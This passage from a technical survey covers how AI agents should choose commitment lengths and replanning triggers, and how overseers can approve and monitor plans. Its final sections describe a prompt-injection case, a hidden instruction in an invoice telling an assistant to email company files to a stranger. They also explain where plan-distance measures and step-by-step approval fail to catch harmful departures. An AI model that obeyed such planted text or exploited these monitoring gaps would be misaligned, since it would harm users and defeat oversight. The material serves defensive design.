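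Another commenter suggested refusing to yield just often enough to make bullying unprofitable. With the payoffs above, a driver who keeps going slightly more than 5% of the time against a committed opponent lowers that opponent's expected payoff below −0.5, the value of the coin toss. If the opponent has committed anyway, the driver's own expected payoff falls from −1 to about −1.45. The policy works only if the opponent can predict the response and has not already committed. The two must also agree on what a fair outcome would be, and Kokotajlo's two systems could not.

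Nobody seems to have found a general solution. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) claimed to have one, but within days its author reported a potentially fatal flaw. The author now defends the narrower claim that the method could stop a small overlap between two sides' demands from escalating into disaster. The Center on Long-Term Risk still treats the problem as open in *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (2026). It notes that the ability to make credible commitments could let AI systems cooperate on condition that others do, but could also lock them into incompatible demands.

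### Revising the prior

An updateless agent also has trouble when its prior leaves something out. *Open-minded updatelessness* (Macé, Clifton and Kollin, 2023) describes a driver, Alice, who plays Chicken against a predictor. A normal predictor swerves if it foresees that Alice will keep going no matter what, so she adopts that policy. Then she sees the predictor keep going, and it occurs to her for the first time that some predictors might be crazy and never swerve.

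A *closed-minded* Alice keeps to her policy and crashes. An *open-minded* Alice asks what prior she should have had at the start, given the possibilities she now knows about, and follows the best policy under that prior. If that prior gives probability c to the predictor being crazy, never swerving has an expected value of −10c, and swerving when the predictor doesn't has an expected value of −1. She should therefore swerve if c is above 1/10.

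Alice corrects the prior for what she had overlooked and still chooses the policy as if she were at the start. This differs from ordinary updating, in which she would raise the probability of a crazy predictor because she had just seen one fail to swerve.

A normal predictor that foresees all this can exploit Alice's open-mindedness by deliberately keeping going, so that she thinks of crazy predictors and swerves. She then gets −1 instead of the 0 she would have got if closed-minded. Macé and colleagues show that no agent can always follow the best policy by its revised prior and also always avoid this kind of exploitation. They prefer following the best policy, which gives Alice a better average result here. If c is 0.2, open-minded Alice averages −1 even though normal predictors exploit her every time, while closed-minded Alice averages −2.

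*In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (Demski 2024) gives another reason to let the prior change. Suppose the predictor from the counterfactual mugging comes back every week and asks for another 100 because of the same coin toss. The prior still gives heads a probability of 1/2, so the updateless agent values each week's payment at 4,950 and keeps paying. After a year it has paid 5,200 and received nothing. This is still correct by its prior, but most people would want the agent to stop at some point. It never will unless something besides its original prior can influence the decision.

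Open-minded agents don't yet have a settled rule for making the revision. Pettigrew's *How should your beliefs change when your awareness grows?* says that philosophers have a well-developed account of how to respond to new evidence, but no satisfactory account of how to respond to possibilities an agent had never considered. Alice's decision depends on whether c should have been above or below 1/10, and two careful agents could disagree about that. Until such a rule exists, a designer can limit commitments to cases where it is clear how others will respond, such as paying for a rescue, and leave the agent free to replan in other cases.

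## Choose how long to commit and when to reconsider

An agent that can replan might do so after every action, after every tenth, or only when something goes wrong. Its *commitment length* is the number of steps it executes before it replans. A *reconsideration trigger* is an event that makes it reconsider its plan before then. A designer can set both, and the best settings depend on how much time and computation replanning takes and how quickly plans go out of date.

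### What replanning gains and loses

A new plan can use information that the old one lacked, but making it takes computation and time, and switching to it can waste work already done. Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When to Plan*, describe this trade-off for agents built on language models. In outline, the agent should replan if

E[ V(new plan) − V(old plan) ] > computation + delay + instability,

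where V is the reward the agent can expect from its current situation under each plan.

Instability is the harm caused by frequent changes of plan. Paglieri and colleagues model it as proportional to how often the agent plans, multiplied by how poor its plans are, so in their model an agent with perfect plans could switch without harm. Switching may still harm a physical robot. *PLGRIM* (Kim, Bouman and colleagues, 2021) discusses a robot that explores unknown terrain and has to swerve around unexpected hazards. If a new plan requires a sharper turn than the robot can make, the robot may lose stability and end the mission.

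The left side of the inequality tends to grow as the agent acts, because the old plan gradually stops fitting the situation. Paglieri and colleagues call this *plan drift*. Drift is faster when the plan is detailed, the agent's model is inaccurate or the environment is volatile.

A simple model turns the trade-off into a number. Suppose that each replan costs c, and that a plan loses nothing on its first step, a on its second, 2a on its third, and so on. With a commitment length of m, the average loss per step is

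c/m + a(m − 1)/2,

which is lowest at m = √(2c/a). If c is 2 and a is 0.04, the best length is 10.

| Commitment length | Cost of replanning, per step | Loss from an outdated plan, per step | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | 0.00 | 2.00 |
| 5 | 0.40 | 0.08 | 0.48 |
| 10 | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.38 |
| 20 | 0.10 | 0.38 | 0.48 |
| 40 | 0.05 | 0.78 | 0.83 |

Halving or doubling the best length raises the loss by only about a quarter, so a rough estimate is usually enough. But replanning at every step makes the loss more than five times the minimum. Errors in the inputs have a fairly small effect on the best length because of the square root. If each replanning adds four times as much loss, the best length only doubles.

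This model assumes that plans decay steadily. Often a plan stays good until a single event ruins it, and in those cases replanning when a trigger fires works better than replanning after any fixed number of steps. Suppose an agent is 20 steps from a target that has a 2% chance of vanishing at each step. If the agent never checks, it wastes an average of 3.4 steps per trip walking towards a target that has vanished. Replanning before every step would prevent this, but if planning takes as long as moving one step, it would add 19 steps to every trip on which the target survives. A trigger that fires when the target vanishes also prevents the wasted steps, and it makes the agent replan on only a third of its trips.

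The trigger works only if the agent keeps observing the world. Some agents observe at every step while keeping to their plans, but others execute several actions without observing. Those agents can't respond to a trigger until they observe again, so they may not discover a problem until their commitment ends.

### Plans as filters

An agent that keeps looking will notice many possible reasons to change its plan, and considering each one properly would take as much effort as replanning constantly. *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning* (Bratman, Israel and Pollack, 1988) proposes to solve this with an architecture in which the agent's current plans determine which options it considers at all.

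The agent's plans are partial. It may have decided to buy a book today without deciding which route to take or how to pay. One component proposes ways to fill in such gaps, and another proposes options in response to changes in the environment. Each proposal then goes through these steps:

1. A *compatibility filter* checks whether the option conflicts with the agent's existing plans. If it doesn't, the option goes on to deliberation.
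2. At the same time, a *filter override* checks whether the option meets any of a set of conditions that the designer considers important enough to justify a second look.
3. If the option conflicts with a plan and meets none of those conditions, the agent ignores it.
4. If it conflicts with a plan but does meet one, the agent deliberates between the new option and the intention it conflicts with. It may still keep the old intention.

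A plan that leaves details open is easier to keep because it conflicts with fewer other plans, which gives the agent fewer occasions to reconsider. For example, a plan to spend all one's cash at lunch conflicts with a plan to pay cash for a book, but not with a plan to buy the book without specifying how to pay.

Bratman and colleagues illustrate the override with Rosie, a robot that repairs computer equipment. Rosie sets out to fix a faulty display by replacing its tube, and brings a new tube.

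| What Rosie finds | Does it reconsider? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The contrast is turned down | Yes | Turning it up is much cheaper than a new tube, so reconsidering pays |
| The old tube is repairable, and repair is slightly better | Yes | The deliberation costs more than the repair saves |
| The old tube is repairable but likely to fail again soon | Yes | Rosie keeps its plan, so the deliberation was wasted |
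| There is a spare tube, worse than the one it brought | No | Rosie loses nothing |
| There is a slightly better spare, and comparing them is easy | No | Rosie misses a worthwhile change |
| There is a slightly better spare, but comparing them would disrupt other work | No | Rosie is right to carry on |

In the last row, Rosie uses a tube that it would have rejected if it had thought about the choice. Bratman and colleagues don't count this as a fault, because the better tube wasn't worth the thought needed to choose it. An observer who compares an agent's actions only with the best available ones would wrongly count Rosie's choice as an error.

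No override can avoid both needless deliberation and missed opportunities. A more sensitive one misses fewer opportunities but makes the agent deliberate needlessly more often. Bratman and colleagues point out that if an agent deliberated exactly when doing so would lead to a worthwhile change, it might as well skip the deliberation and take the new option.

The designer can still set the override to do well on average over many similar cases. Let q be the probability that deliberation changes the plan, g the average gain when it does, and c the loss from deliberating. The override should fire if q × g is greater than c. If deliberation takes ten minutes and saves an hour in one case out of four, it saves 15 minutes on average, which is more than it takes, so it is worth doing. If it saves an hour in only one case out of ten, it saves six minutes on average and is not worth doing.

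### A cheap test for reopening a plan

Bratman and colleagues did not specify which conditions should trigger the override. Martha Pollack and a colleague, Ringuette, gave an early answer using a simulated grid they built, called the Tileworld. An agent moves around the grid and earns points by filling holes, which appear and disappear at random. Their override is triggered when a new hole is worth at least a fixed number of points more than the current target.

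Cariani objects in *Intention Reconsideration in Artificial Agents* that this rule is too closely tied to one task. If the agent only has to reach a certain total as soon as possible, a small hole nearby may be better than a large one far away. Comparing how desirable the two options are overall would work for any task, but the agent would have to do most of its deliberation just to decide whether to deliberate.

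Cariani therefore breaks desirability down into *determinants*, such as points and distance, and uses only those that the agent knows at little or no cost. Let dᵢ(o) be how good option o is on determinant i, and τᵢ the threshold for that determinant. The override fires if, for at least one i,

dᵢ(new option) − dᵢ(current intention) > τᵢ.

Suppose the agent is heading for a hole worth 3 points and 10 steps away, and its thresholds are 3 points and 5 steps.

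| New hole | Better by | Does the override fire? |
|---|---|---|
| 7 points, 30 steps away | 4 points | Yes, though deliberation may reject it as too far |
| 1 point, 2 steps away | 8 steps | Yes, though deliberation may reject it as worth too little |
| 5 points, 6 steps away | 2 points and 4 steps | No |

The bottom hole is better than the target in both respects, yet the agent never considers it because the rule tests each determinant separately and doesn't combine several modest improvements. A designer could fix the example by adding points per step as another determinant, which takes little computation. But every addition makes the test slower and a little more like deliberation.

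Cariani also suggests that an agent whose preferences don't divide neatly into factors could keep a rough model of them just for this test. The argument for the proposal so far is that an override should be general and need little computation, and the proposal meets these requirements better than the alternatives do. Cariani calls for simulations to compare the proposal with the alternatives.

This test detects attractive new options, but an agent also needs to notice when its existing plan has failed. In Bratman and colleagues' design, an agent drops a plan when it comes to believe the plan is no longer achievable, and the resulting gap in its larger plans prompts it to look for another way.

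In *Deliberation Scheduling for Time-Critical Sequential Decision Making* (1993), Dean, Kaelbling and colleagues describe a planner that computes a policy for a limited set of states, called the *envelope*. It treats everything outside the envelope as a single state, OUT, where the agent follows simple reflexes. In one version, leaving the envelope is the only trigger for replanning.

The size of the envelope then determines how long the agent typically commits. The time for one round of policy improvement grows with the cube of the number of states, so halving the envelope can cut that time to an eighth. But the agent is more likely to leave a smaller envelope. An agent with a 5% chance of leaving at each step will replan about every 20 steps, and one with a 20% chance about every five.

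### Bold and cautious agents in the Tileworld

In 1991, David Kinny and Michael Georgeff used the Tileworld to compare agents that differed in how long they committed to a plan. As Cariani describes it, a *cautious* agent reconsidered at every tick, an intermediate agent reconsidered after a fixed number of ticks, and a *bold* agent finished its current plan before considering another. Bold agents did better when the world changed slowly, because they wasted no time deliberating, while cautious agents did best when it changed very fast. Cariani thinks an override that responds to what has changed would plausibly do better than any of these fixed schedules.

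In a later study, *Principles of Intention Reconsideration*, Schut and Wooldridge tested bold and cautious agents on a 20-by-20 grid where the agent fills a hole just by reaching it. Planning took as long as zero, one, two or four moves. They varied the world's rate of change relative to the agent from 1 to 80, and ran 25 trials of 15,000 steps.

When planning took no time, the bold agent did better in slow worlds and the cautious agent did better once the rate of change passed about 28. When planning took four moves, the cautious agent's performance fell most, because it planned again after every action. Schut and Wooldridge also repeated their own experiments from the year before and got identical results. This checks their simulator but isn't an independent replication of the 1991 study. Their results do agree with that study's on the effect of the world's speed.

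The bold agent outperformed the cautious one when planning was free, which is puzzling because both agents could see the whole grid and replanning took no time. One possible explanation is that deliberation always chose the nearest hole, which isn't always the best choice. The cautious agent applied this rule again at every step, so it had more chances to abandon a hole it had nearly reached. If this explanation is right, the loss came from an imperfect planner, as in ordinary rollout, and a better planner might have removed it.

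Schut and Wooldridge also built an *adaptive* agent that decides for itself when to reconsider. It continues with its plan if

distance to the target < (average distance to a cell) / (estimated new holes since it last deliberated).

If the average distance is 10 and two new holes have probably appeared, the agent continues towards a hole four steps away but reconsiders one six steps away. When planning took no time, this agent beat both others at every rate of change. When planning took a long time, it scored about the same as the bold agent but made far fewer moves.

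The adaptive agent committed for less time when the world changed faster, as one would expect, and also when planning took longer. Schut and Wooldridge explain that more can happen during longer planning, so replanning sooner is attractive. In the square-root model, however, slower planning favours longer commitments because each replan uses more time. Schut and Wooldridge's rule leaves out the time the next deliberation will take, so its behaviour doesn't show that shorter commitments are better when planning is slow.

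### How often language-model agents should plan

Many language-model agents write out their reasoning before every action, much like a cautious Tileworld agent. Paglieri and colleagues tested whether this helps. They had Llama-3.3-70B play two games and told it either to write a new plan every k steps, with k ranging from one upwards, or never to plan. While committed to a plan, the agent kept that plan in view and still saw the new state of the game at every step. They ran each version with 100 random seeds.

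One of the games was Crafter, a survival game similar to Minecraft in which the agent gathers resources and makes tools.

| How often the agent planned | Score in Crafter | Average tokens written |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.343 | 560 |
| Every four steps | 0.379 | 11,511 |
| Every step | 0.349 | 38,836 |

Planning at every step used more than three times as much text as planning every fourth step and lost almost all of the benefit of planning.

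In the other game, the agent had to find a target in a network of points while seeing only nearby points. Planning at intermediate frequencies again worked best. Paglieri and colleagues counted how often agents backtracked to the point they had been at two steps earlier. Agents that planned at every step did this most, apparently because they kept changing plans. Agents that never planned also backtracked a lot.

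These counts fit the idea that frequent planning causes instability, but they don't prove it. Planning at every step also fills the model's context with text, which could distract it from more important information. The best frequency also depends on the model. The much smaller Llama-3.1-8B got sharply worse in Crafter as it planned more often, and Gemini 2.5 Flash did best in the network game when it planned once or not at all. Gemini did poorly in Crafter when it planned constantly, partly because it confused the marker for a plan with other markers it had learned in training.

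Telling the models to plan only when necessary didn't work reliably, because they tended to plan always or never. Paglieri and colleagues instead trained the 8-billion-parameter model to decide when to plan. They first had it imitate 1,024 games in which the larger model had planned every 2 to 12 steps, then trained it further by trial and error in Crafter.

| Version of the 8B model | Score when it never plans | Score when it chooses when to plan |
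|---|---|---|
| Trial and error only | 0.274 | 0.210 |
| Imitation only | 0.286 | 0.343 |
| Imitation, then trial and error | 0.298 | 0.387 |

The smaller, fully trained model slightly exceeded the 70B model's best score of 0.379 and wrote 85% fewer tokens. The 70B model hadn't trained on the game, so the comparison shows how many tokens training can save but doesn't isolate the value of good timing. The difference between the columns is better evidence of the combined value of timing and planning. Learning when to plan made the model worse when it had no examples to imitate.

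Another language model judged that the trained agent completed 20% of its plans within 15 steps and had a good reason for 41% of its plan replacements. After training by imitation alone, the figures were 16% and 35%. Even the better agent therefore replaced many plans for no reason the judge recognised, though some of those plans may have needed more than 15 steps.

Penalising the agent for each token of planning made it plan less often and more briefly, but hardly affected its score. Paglieri and colleagues suggest that an experienced agent absorbs much of the planning into its ordinary choice of actions. The best frequency may therefore fall as training continues, and a setting that suited an early version of an agent may be wrong for a later one. (Written plans have another use, since people can steer the trained agent by supplying them.)

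### Learning how many actions to take before looking again

Committing to actions without observing their results along the way is riskier. In *PACE*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to choose a sequence of actions and how many of them to execute (one, two, four or eight) before observing the environment again. The agent had a fixed budget of decisions, regardless of how many actions each one covered.

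Their example is Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto marked cells and can't pull them back. An agent that always commits to four moves at a time decides to move left three times and then up. It has miscounted the pushes, so the third move left pushes a box into a corner. The puzzle can no longer be solved, but the agent doesn't find this out until it has also walked into a wall. The adaptive agent commits to only the one risky push, then looks at the result. It then commits to longer sequences of safe moves and solves the puzzle using four of its six allowed decisions.

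Errors accumulate quickly in a blind sequence. If each action has an independent 90% chance of being right, the chance that eight in a row are all right is only 43%. In the two puzzle games, Li and colleagues found that longer sequences were even less reliable than the success rate of single actions would predict if errors were independent.

They compared the adaptive agent with every fixed length from one to eight in two puzzle games, the text-based household simulator ALFWorld, and the text-based science laboratory ScienceWorld.

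| Setting | Best fixed length | Success at that length | Success with learned lengths | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sliding puzzle | 3 | 45.3% | 60.9% | 15.6 |
| Sokoban | 8 | 32.8% | 35.9% | 3.1 |
| ALFWorld, familiar rooms | 4 or 7 | 45.7% | 54.3% | 8.6 |
| ALFWorld, new rooms | 7 or 8 | 38.5% | 48.7% | 10.3 |
| ScienceWorld, short tasks | 6 | 34.8% | 44.9% | 10.1 |
| ScienceWorld, medium tasks | 5 or 7 | 58.2% | 69.1% | 10.9 |
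| ScienceWorld, long tasks | 8 | 44.3% | 57.4% | 13.1 |

The adaptive agent also used fewer decisions in every setting. Li and colleagues picked the best fixed length after seeing the results, which favours the fixed agents. But those agents used the network trained with variable lengths, and might have done better with one trained at a fixed length. The best fixed lengths are long partly because of the budget. In the short ScienceWorld tasks, an agent allowed six decisions with a length of one could take only six actions, and the reference solutions needed between 6 and 22. Learned lengths still had an advantage of between 4.7 and 15.0 points when Li and colleagues increased the budgets without retraining.

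The Sokoban result is the weakest, even though Sokoban best illustrates the idea. The reported percentages are consistent with a test of 64 puzzles, which would make the gain only two more puzzles solved. The largest gain came in the sliding puzzle, where the agent can undo every move, so avoiding irreversible mistakes is probably not the main source of the improvement. Li and colleagues say their data don't show which individual choices of length helped.

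They also prove a condition under which varying the length must help. Take an agent that always uses length h, and suppose it reaches some history x with probability ρ greater than zero. Suppose that using a different length there, and returning to h afterwards, would raise its chance of success from that point by Δ. An agent that uses the different length only at x then has a higher overall chance of success, by exactly

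ρ × Δ.

The proof uses the same kind of hybrid as the principle of optimality. If the fixed agent reaches a risky push in 30% of puzzles, and looking immediately after the push raises its chance of success there by 20 percentage points, the hybrid solves an additional 6% of all puzzles. If the condition holds for the best fixed length, some variable rule beats every fixed length in the set.

The condition is easy to meet, since one length is unlikely to be best in every situation an agent could reach. It is harder to recognise when a different length would be better, and the proposition doesn't guarantee that training will teach an agent to do so. Prompting alone gave mixed results. When Li and colleagues let GPT-5.6-Terra choose its own lengths, it solved 57.8% of the Sokoban puzzles, compared with 43.8% at its best fixed length. In the short ScienceWorld tasks, it managed 46.3%, compared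 with 58.2% at its best fixed length.

### Action chunks in robot learning

Robots that learn from demonstrations often work the same way. The controller outputs an *action chunk*, a short sequence of movements, and executes it without using new observations. Li and colleagues describe several attempts from 2025 and 2026 to replace the usual fixed chunk length. Some use a rule to cut chunks short while the robot is running. Others learn to estimate the value of different lengths, and one trains a separate component to choose the length without changing the robot's existing controller.

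Li and colleagues tested a rule, based on a method for robots, that ends a commitment when the controller becomes unsure of its next action. Even with the threshold that worked best on the test tasks, the rule equalled the best fixed length in one of their seven settings and did worse in the other six. In the long ScienceWorld tasks, it succeeded 4.9% of the time, compared with 44.3% for the best fixed length. Uncertainty about the next action is a poor measure of risk because an agent may be unsure which of two equally good actions to take, or confident about an action that turns out to be a mistake.

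These tests involved puzzles and text, so they don't show how well the rule works on a robot. They also paused while the agent planned, but a robot's surroundings keep changing. If a robot acts every 0.05 seconds and takes 0.2 seconds to plan, it needs at least four more actions from the old plan, or a safe way to wait, until the new plan is ready.

Dean and colleagues had already described a system of this kind, in which planning and execution run in parallel and exchange information every n ticks. The planner has to prepare for the states the agent is likely to be in when the new plan arrives, since the current state will be out of date by then. A robot that plans for its current state will start each new plan slightly behind, and it may jerk at each switch.

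### Setting the length and the triggers

A designer can set the commitment length and the triggers in this order:

1. Fix the objective and the planner first. Bansal and colleagues' controller did much better when it executed whole plans, but the real fault was an objective that let it keep postponing the goal. A longer commitment can hide such a fault without removing it.

2. Find the limits. If the world doesn't wait, the agent can't commit for less time than it takes to plan. If it acts blind, it should look immediately before and after any action that it can't undo.

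3. Test a few lengths, such as 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 steps, over many runs of realistic tasks. Count the cost of planning as well as the success rate. Because the loss usually changes slowly near the best length, there is little point in testing every value.

4. Add triggers for events that make the plan useless. The agent should reopen its plan if the goal has vanished, a later step has become impossible, or the situation is one that the plan doesn't cover. These checks are usually cheap, and they allow a longer commitment the rest of the time.

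5. Add triggers for new opportunities, with a separate threshold for each feature that the agent can check cheaply.

6. Require a margin before the agent switches plans. If its estimate of each plan's cost can be wrong by 2 in either direction, an apparent saving of up to 4 may be an illusion. The margin should also cover the work that switching would waste. Fortified rollout applies a similar rule with no margin, since it keeps the stored plan unless the new one looks at least as good.

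7. Check the thresholds against records of what the agent did, and repeat the tests after changing the model or the task.

To check a threshold, the designer needs to know what happened when the trigger fired and what would have happened if it had fired in the other cases. The first is in the agent's records. To estimate the second, the designer can run the full deliberation afterwards on a random sample of the options that the agent ignored.

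Suppose a trigger fired 200 times and each deliberation took 10 seconds, for a total of 2,000 seconds. If 30 of those deliberations changed the plan and saved 40 seconds each, they saved 1,200 seconds in total, so the trigger is too sensitive. Suppose also that in a sample of 100 ignored options, deliberation would have changed the plan four times and saved 50 seconds each time. Deliberating about all 100 would have taken 1,000 seconds and saved 200, so the agent was right to ignore those options as a group. Cases close to the threshold are the most informative, because those are the ones a small adjustment would affect. Bratman and colleagues suggest that an agent could eventually adjust its own thresholds, raising them after too much fruitless deliberation and lowering them after too many missed opportunities.

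Some problems are visible in the agent's behaviour.

| Sign | Likely fault | What to try first |
|---|---|---|
| The agent alternates between the same two plans | It replans too often, or switches for differences smaller than its errors | A longer commitment or a larger margin |
| It keeps returning to places it has just left | It replans too often, or has no plan to follow | Both longer and shorter commitments |
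| It pursues a goal that has vanished | It commits for too long, or lacks a trigger | A check that the goal still exists |
| It makes irreversible mistakes partway through a blind sequence | It doesn't look often enough near risky actions | A commitment length of one for those actions |
| Deliberation hardly ever changes its plan | Its triggers are too sensitive | Higher thresholds |
| It often ignores much better options | Its triggers are not sensitive enough | Lower thresholds, or another feature to check |

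None of these signs is conclusive. An agent exploring a maze has to turn back at dead ends, so the amount of backtracking means little unless the designer compares it with that of a successful agent in the same maze. A change of plan after a real surprise isn't oscillation, even if the agent later changes back. When an agent pursues a goal that has vanished, the designer should check whether it had observed that the goal was gone. If it hadn't looked, it needs a shorter commitment. If it had looked and carried on anyway, a shorter commitment may not help, because the agent may have failed to connect what it saw with its plan.

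## Choose what an overseer approves and monitors

An overseer who approves a plan needs to know what they are agreeing to, even if the agent's commitment length and triggers are well chosen. Suppose a software agent has to move a company's customer records to a new database. It plans to copy the records, check the copy, switch the website to the new database, delete the old one and report back. The overseer could approve this plan, the agent's whole policy, or each action just before the agent takes it.

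| What the overseer approves | What they learn | What they still don't know |
|---|---|---|
| The plan | What the agent will do if everything goes as expected | What it will do if the copy is faulty, or after it replans |
| The policy | What it will do in every situation | Which situations will arise, and often what the policy contains, because few are short enough to read |
| The next action | What it is about to do | What the action is preparing for |

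Even the ten-step problem with two possible observations needed a policy with 1,023 entries. A language model's weights also fix a policy, because they determine how likely each action is after any history, but nobody can read the policy from the weights. An overseer can instead test the policy on a sample of situations. If the agent takes no harmful action in 300 situations drawn at random, the overseer can be about 95% confident that it acts harmfully in fewer than 1% of such situations. This gives little assurance if an attacker is searching for the situations in which the agent does act harmfully.

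### Predictable plans and safe ones

If the agent's policy is to delete the old database whatever the check finds, its behaviour is easy to predict, but it will destroy the only good records whenever the copy is faulty. A replanner that saw the faulty copy could keep the old database. It may also be easier to correct, because nobody has to rewrite a stored policy. (This assumes that the agent doesn't act to prevent changes to its goal.)

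But an overseer can prepare only for what they can foresee, and an agent can soon depart from an approved plan. If each reconsideration has an independent 2% chance of changing the agent's course, the plan survives n reconsiderations with probability 0.98ⁿ, which is 0.92 for 4 reconsiderations, 0.67 for 20 and 0.13 for 100.

Reconsidering less often reduces accidental changes of plan if the 2% comes from noise, as when a language model happens to write a different plan on a second try. If the 2% is instead the chance that real news has ruined the plan since the last review, an agent that reviews a fifth as often has five times as much news to respond to each time. Each review then changes the plan with probability 1 − 0.98⁵, or 9.6%, so the plan survives four reviews with probability 0.67, the same as before. The agent abandons its plan just as often, but only after carrying out more of a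 plan that no longer works.

Reconsiderations may not be independent either. Suppose half of all approved plans are sound and never change, while the rest have a 4% chance of changing at each review. The average chance of change starts at 2%, but 72% of plans survive 20 reviews, compared with 67% if every plan had a 2% chance at each review. A plan that has survived ten reviews has a 60% chance of being sound.

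New information can also make a change of plan certain. An agent that followed Lucassen and colleagues' criterion for stepping back would drop its plan whenever a fresh one would change its next action. If its planner always gave the same answer to the same information, a hundred reviews without new information would be no riskier than one, but a single discovery could make the agent drop the plan. The hyperbolic discounter changes its plan even without new information, because by day 25 it no longer wants to wait for the $110, however reliable it seemed before.

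### Measuring departures from a plan

To monitor a plan, an overseer needs to measure how far the agent has departed from it. In *Plan stability*, Fox, Gerevini and colleagues (2006) proposed judging a replacement plan partly by how close it stays to the original. They measured the distance between two plans as the number of actions the new plan drops plus the number it adds, counting repeated actions separately.

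In *Optimally stable plan repair*, Saetti and Scala (2025) describe an agent that has made one of seven planned moves across a grid when it finds a wall in its way. The shortest new plan takes six moves. It adds five moves and drops six (counting the one already made), so its distance from the original is 11. Another plan goes around the wall and rejoins the old route. It takes eight moves, two more than the shortest plan, but its distance is only 7. Saetti and Scala argue that stability matters when people have put considerable effort into checking the original plan, because a similar plan is easier for them to follow.

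This distance ignores the order of actions. If the database agent decided to check the copy only after deleting the old database, its plan would still contain the same five actions, so its distance from the approved plan would be 0.

Patrón and Birch (2009), in *Plan proximity*, therefore find the longest series of actions that both plans contain in the same order, then divide the number of actions left over in the two plans by the total number of actions in both. The reordered database plan shares a series of four actions with the approved one, and each plan has one left over, so the difference is 2/10, or 0.2. Patrón and Birch combine this figure with the share of facts that differ between the plans' expected final states. The agent expects the same final state from both plans, so with equal weights the plans are 90% similar.

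The plan difference is still a poor guide to danger. An agent that kept the approved order but added three harmless log entries would have a plan difference of 3/13, or 0.23, which is larger than the difference for deleting the records before checking the copy. Irreversible actions need their own rule, such as requiring fresh approval for the deletion if any step planned before it hasn't happened.

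A departure from the written plan also isn't a divergence if the approved policy called for it, as when the agent keeps the old database because the check failed. The overseer therefore has to compare the agent's actions with the policy as well as with the plan.

### Whether written plans govern what agents do

Language-model agents can write their plans in plain English, but this helps an overseer only if the plans influence what the agents do. *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (Oota, Herrera and colleagues, 2026) tested three models on simulated household chores (ALFWorld), web browsing (Mind2Web and WebArena) and software repair (SWE-bench Verified). Each model wrote a plan and then acted one step at a time, with the plan in view but not enforced. A checker counted the plan as kept if the model's actions matched every checkable step in the declared order, even with other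 actions in between.

The agents kept between 12% and 68% of their plans, depending on the model and the task. They kept long plans much less often than short ones.

| Task and model | Shortest plans | 4–5 steps | 6–7 steps | 8–10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, Gemma-4-26B | 92% | 50% | 5% | 0% |
| Mind2Web, DeepSeek-V4 | 73% | 39% | 31% | 10% |
| SWE-bench Verified, Qwen3.6-35B | 48% | 22% | 14% | 6% |
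| WebArena, DeepSeek-V4 | 85% | 69% | 64% | 45% |

The Mind2Web figures are roughly what we would expect if the agent kept each step with a probability of 0.81, which would give about 39%, 25% and 15% for the three longer groups. But the test is strict because one missed step counts as a failure, and some departures were probably sensible. For example, an agent that plans to search three cupboards can stop if it finds the object in the first.

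Oota and colleagues also built software that enforces the structure of the plan, which raised success from 48% to 92% on the household chores and from 36% to 44% on software repair. Following the plan more closely may not explain the whole gain. The type of plan that worked best on the chores requires carrying out several candidate plans and keeping the most promising result, which isn't possible when actions can't be undone. The models were also poor at choosing a type of plan for each task. Always using the single best type worked better than letting the model choose, for every combination of model and task set.

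People often write the plan themselves and put it in the agent's instructions. Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026), in *From Plan to Action*, examined 21,120 runs in which four models tried to fix software bugs. The standard plan had four phases: find the relevant code, reproduce the bug with a new test, patch the code, and validate the patch. They scored each run from 0 to 1 in three ways:

- the share of the plan's phases that appear in the run;
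- the share of the plan's phases whose first appearances are in the right order;
- the number of phases in the plan, divided by the number of different phases in the plan and the run together, which falls if the agent adds phases of its own.

The overall score is the cube root of the product of the three scores. An agent that finds the code, patches it and submits the result scores 0.5, 0.5 and 1, or 0.63 overall. Because only first appearances count, an agent that validates its patch and then edits the code again without retesting it can still get a perfect score. An overseer who used this measure would need to check separately that the last test came after the last edit.

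The models departed from the plan in different ways. GPT-5 mini usually skipped reproducing the bug. Devstral-small kept the phases in order but added others, while DeepSeek-V3 added almost nothing but often left phases out or changed their order. The models followed the plan more closely in runs that fixed the bug, although this could be partly because those bugs were easier.

The experiments that varied the plan are better evidence. Removing the plan lowered success, and repeating it every five steps reduced violations and raised success. Compliance fell by an average of 13% on a harder set of bugs. A poor plan did more harm than no plan, and even sensible extra phases could lower success if they came early and clashed with the model's usual way of working. An overseer who makes an agent follow a plan therefore takes on responsibility for the plan's quality.

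Paglieri and colleagues had people guide one of the agents in their planning-frequency study as it played Crafter. A person gave it short plans, such as going east to look for iron, or placing a crafting table and then a furnace next to it. After about 20 attempts, the agent collected a diamond and finished the game, which no agent had done on its own, even in the best of 100 runs. Under guidance, it also sealed itself into a cave for the night, a behavior that hadn't appeared in any training run. It followed instructions more reliably than the untrained model or the version trained by imitation alone.

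The best of about 20 guided runs demonstrates what the agent can do with guidance, but doesn't establish how often it succeeds. Because the person kept supplying new plans during the game, the run shows that people can steer the agent over short periods, not that it would carry out a long plan approved at the start. On its own, the agent could write a sound plan and still fail to execute it. In one run, it noted that an iron pickaxe requires a furnace, collected the iron, and then tried to make the pickaxe without making sure a furnace was within reach.

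### Approving a whole plan and fixing it

Fixing the plan can protect an agent against *prompt injection*, in which someone hides instructions in a web page, email or file that the agent will read. A *plan-then-execute* design has three steps:

1. The agent writes its plan from the user's request alone, before it reads anything an outsider could have written.
2. The overseer or a separate program approves the plan.
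3. Ordinary software carries out the approved actions and refuses all others, whatever the agent reads along the way.

Suppose an assistant's approved plan is to read the month's invoices, add them up and email the total to the accountant. If an invoice contains a hidden instruction to email the company's files to a stranger, the instruction has no effect, because that action isn't in the plan. But an outsider can still corrupt the content of an approved action by putting a false amount in an invoice. The design also fails if the plan leaves an important detail open, for example by having the assistant look up the accountant's address in the invoices.

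This protection makes the agent less flexible. If one invoice is unreadable, the assistant can only give up or send the wrong total. The designer can add branches, such as asking the user about any unreadable invoice, which turns the plan into a small policy. But if a branch depends on text that an outsider wrote, the outsider can choose which branch the agent takes, so every branch has to be acceptable even when it is the wrong one. The plan also has to be good, because the agent can't switch to a better one partway through the task.

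### Approving each step

An overseer who approves every action can stop the deletion at the last moment, but may not notice that several harmless-looking actions are leading up to something harmful.

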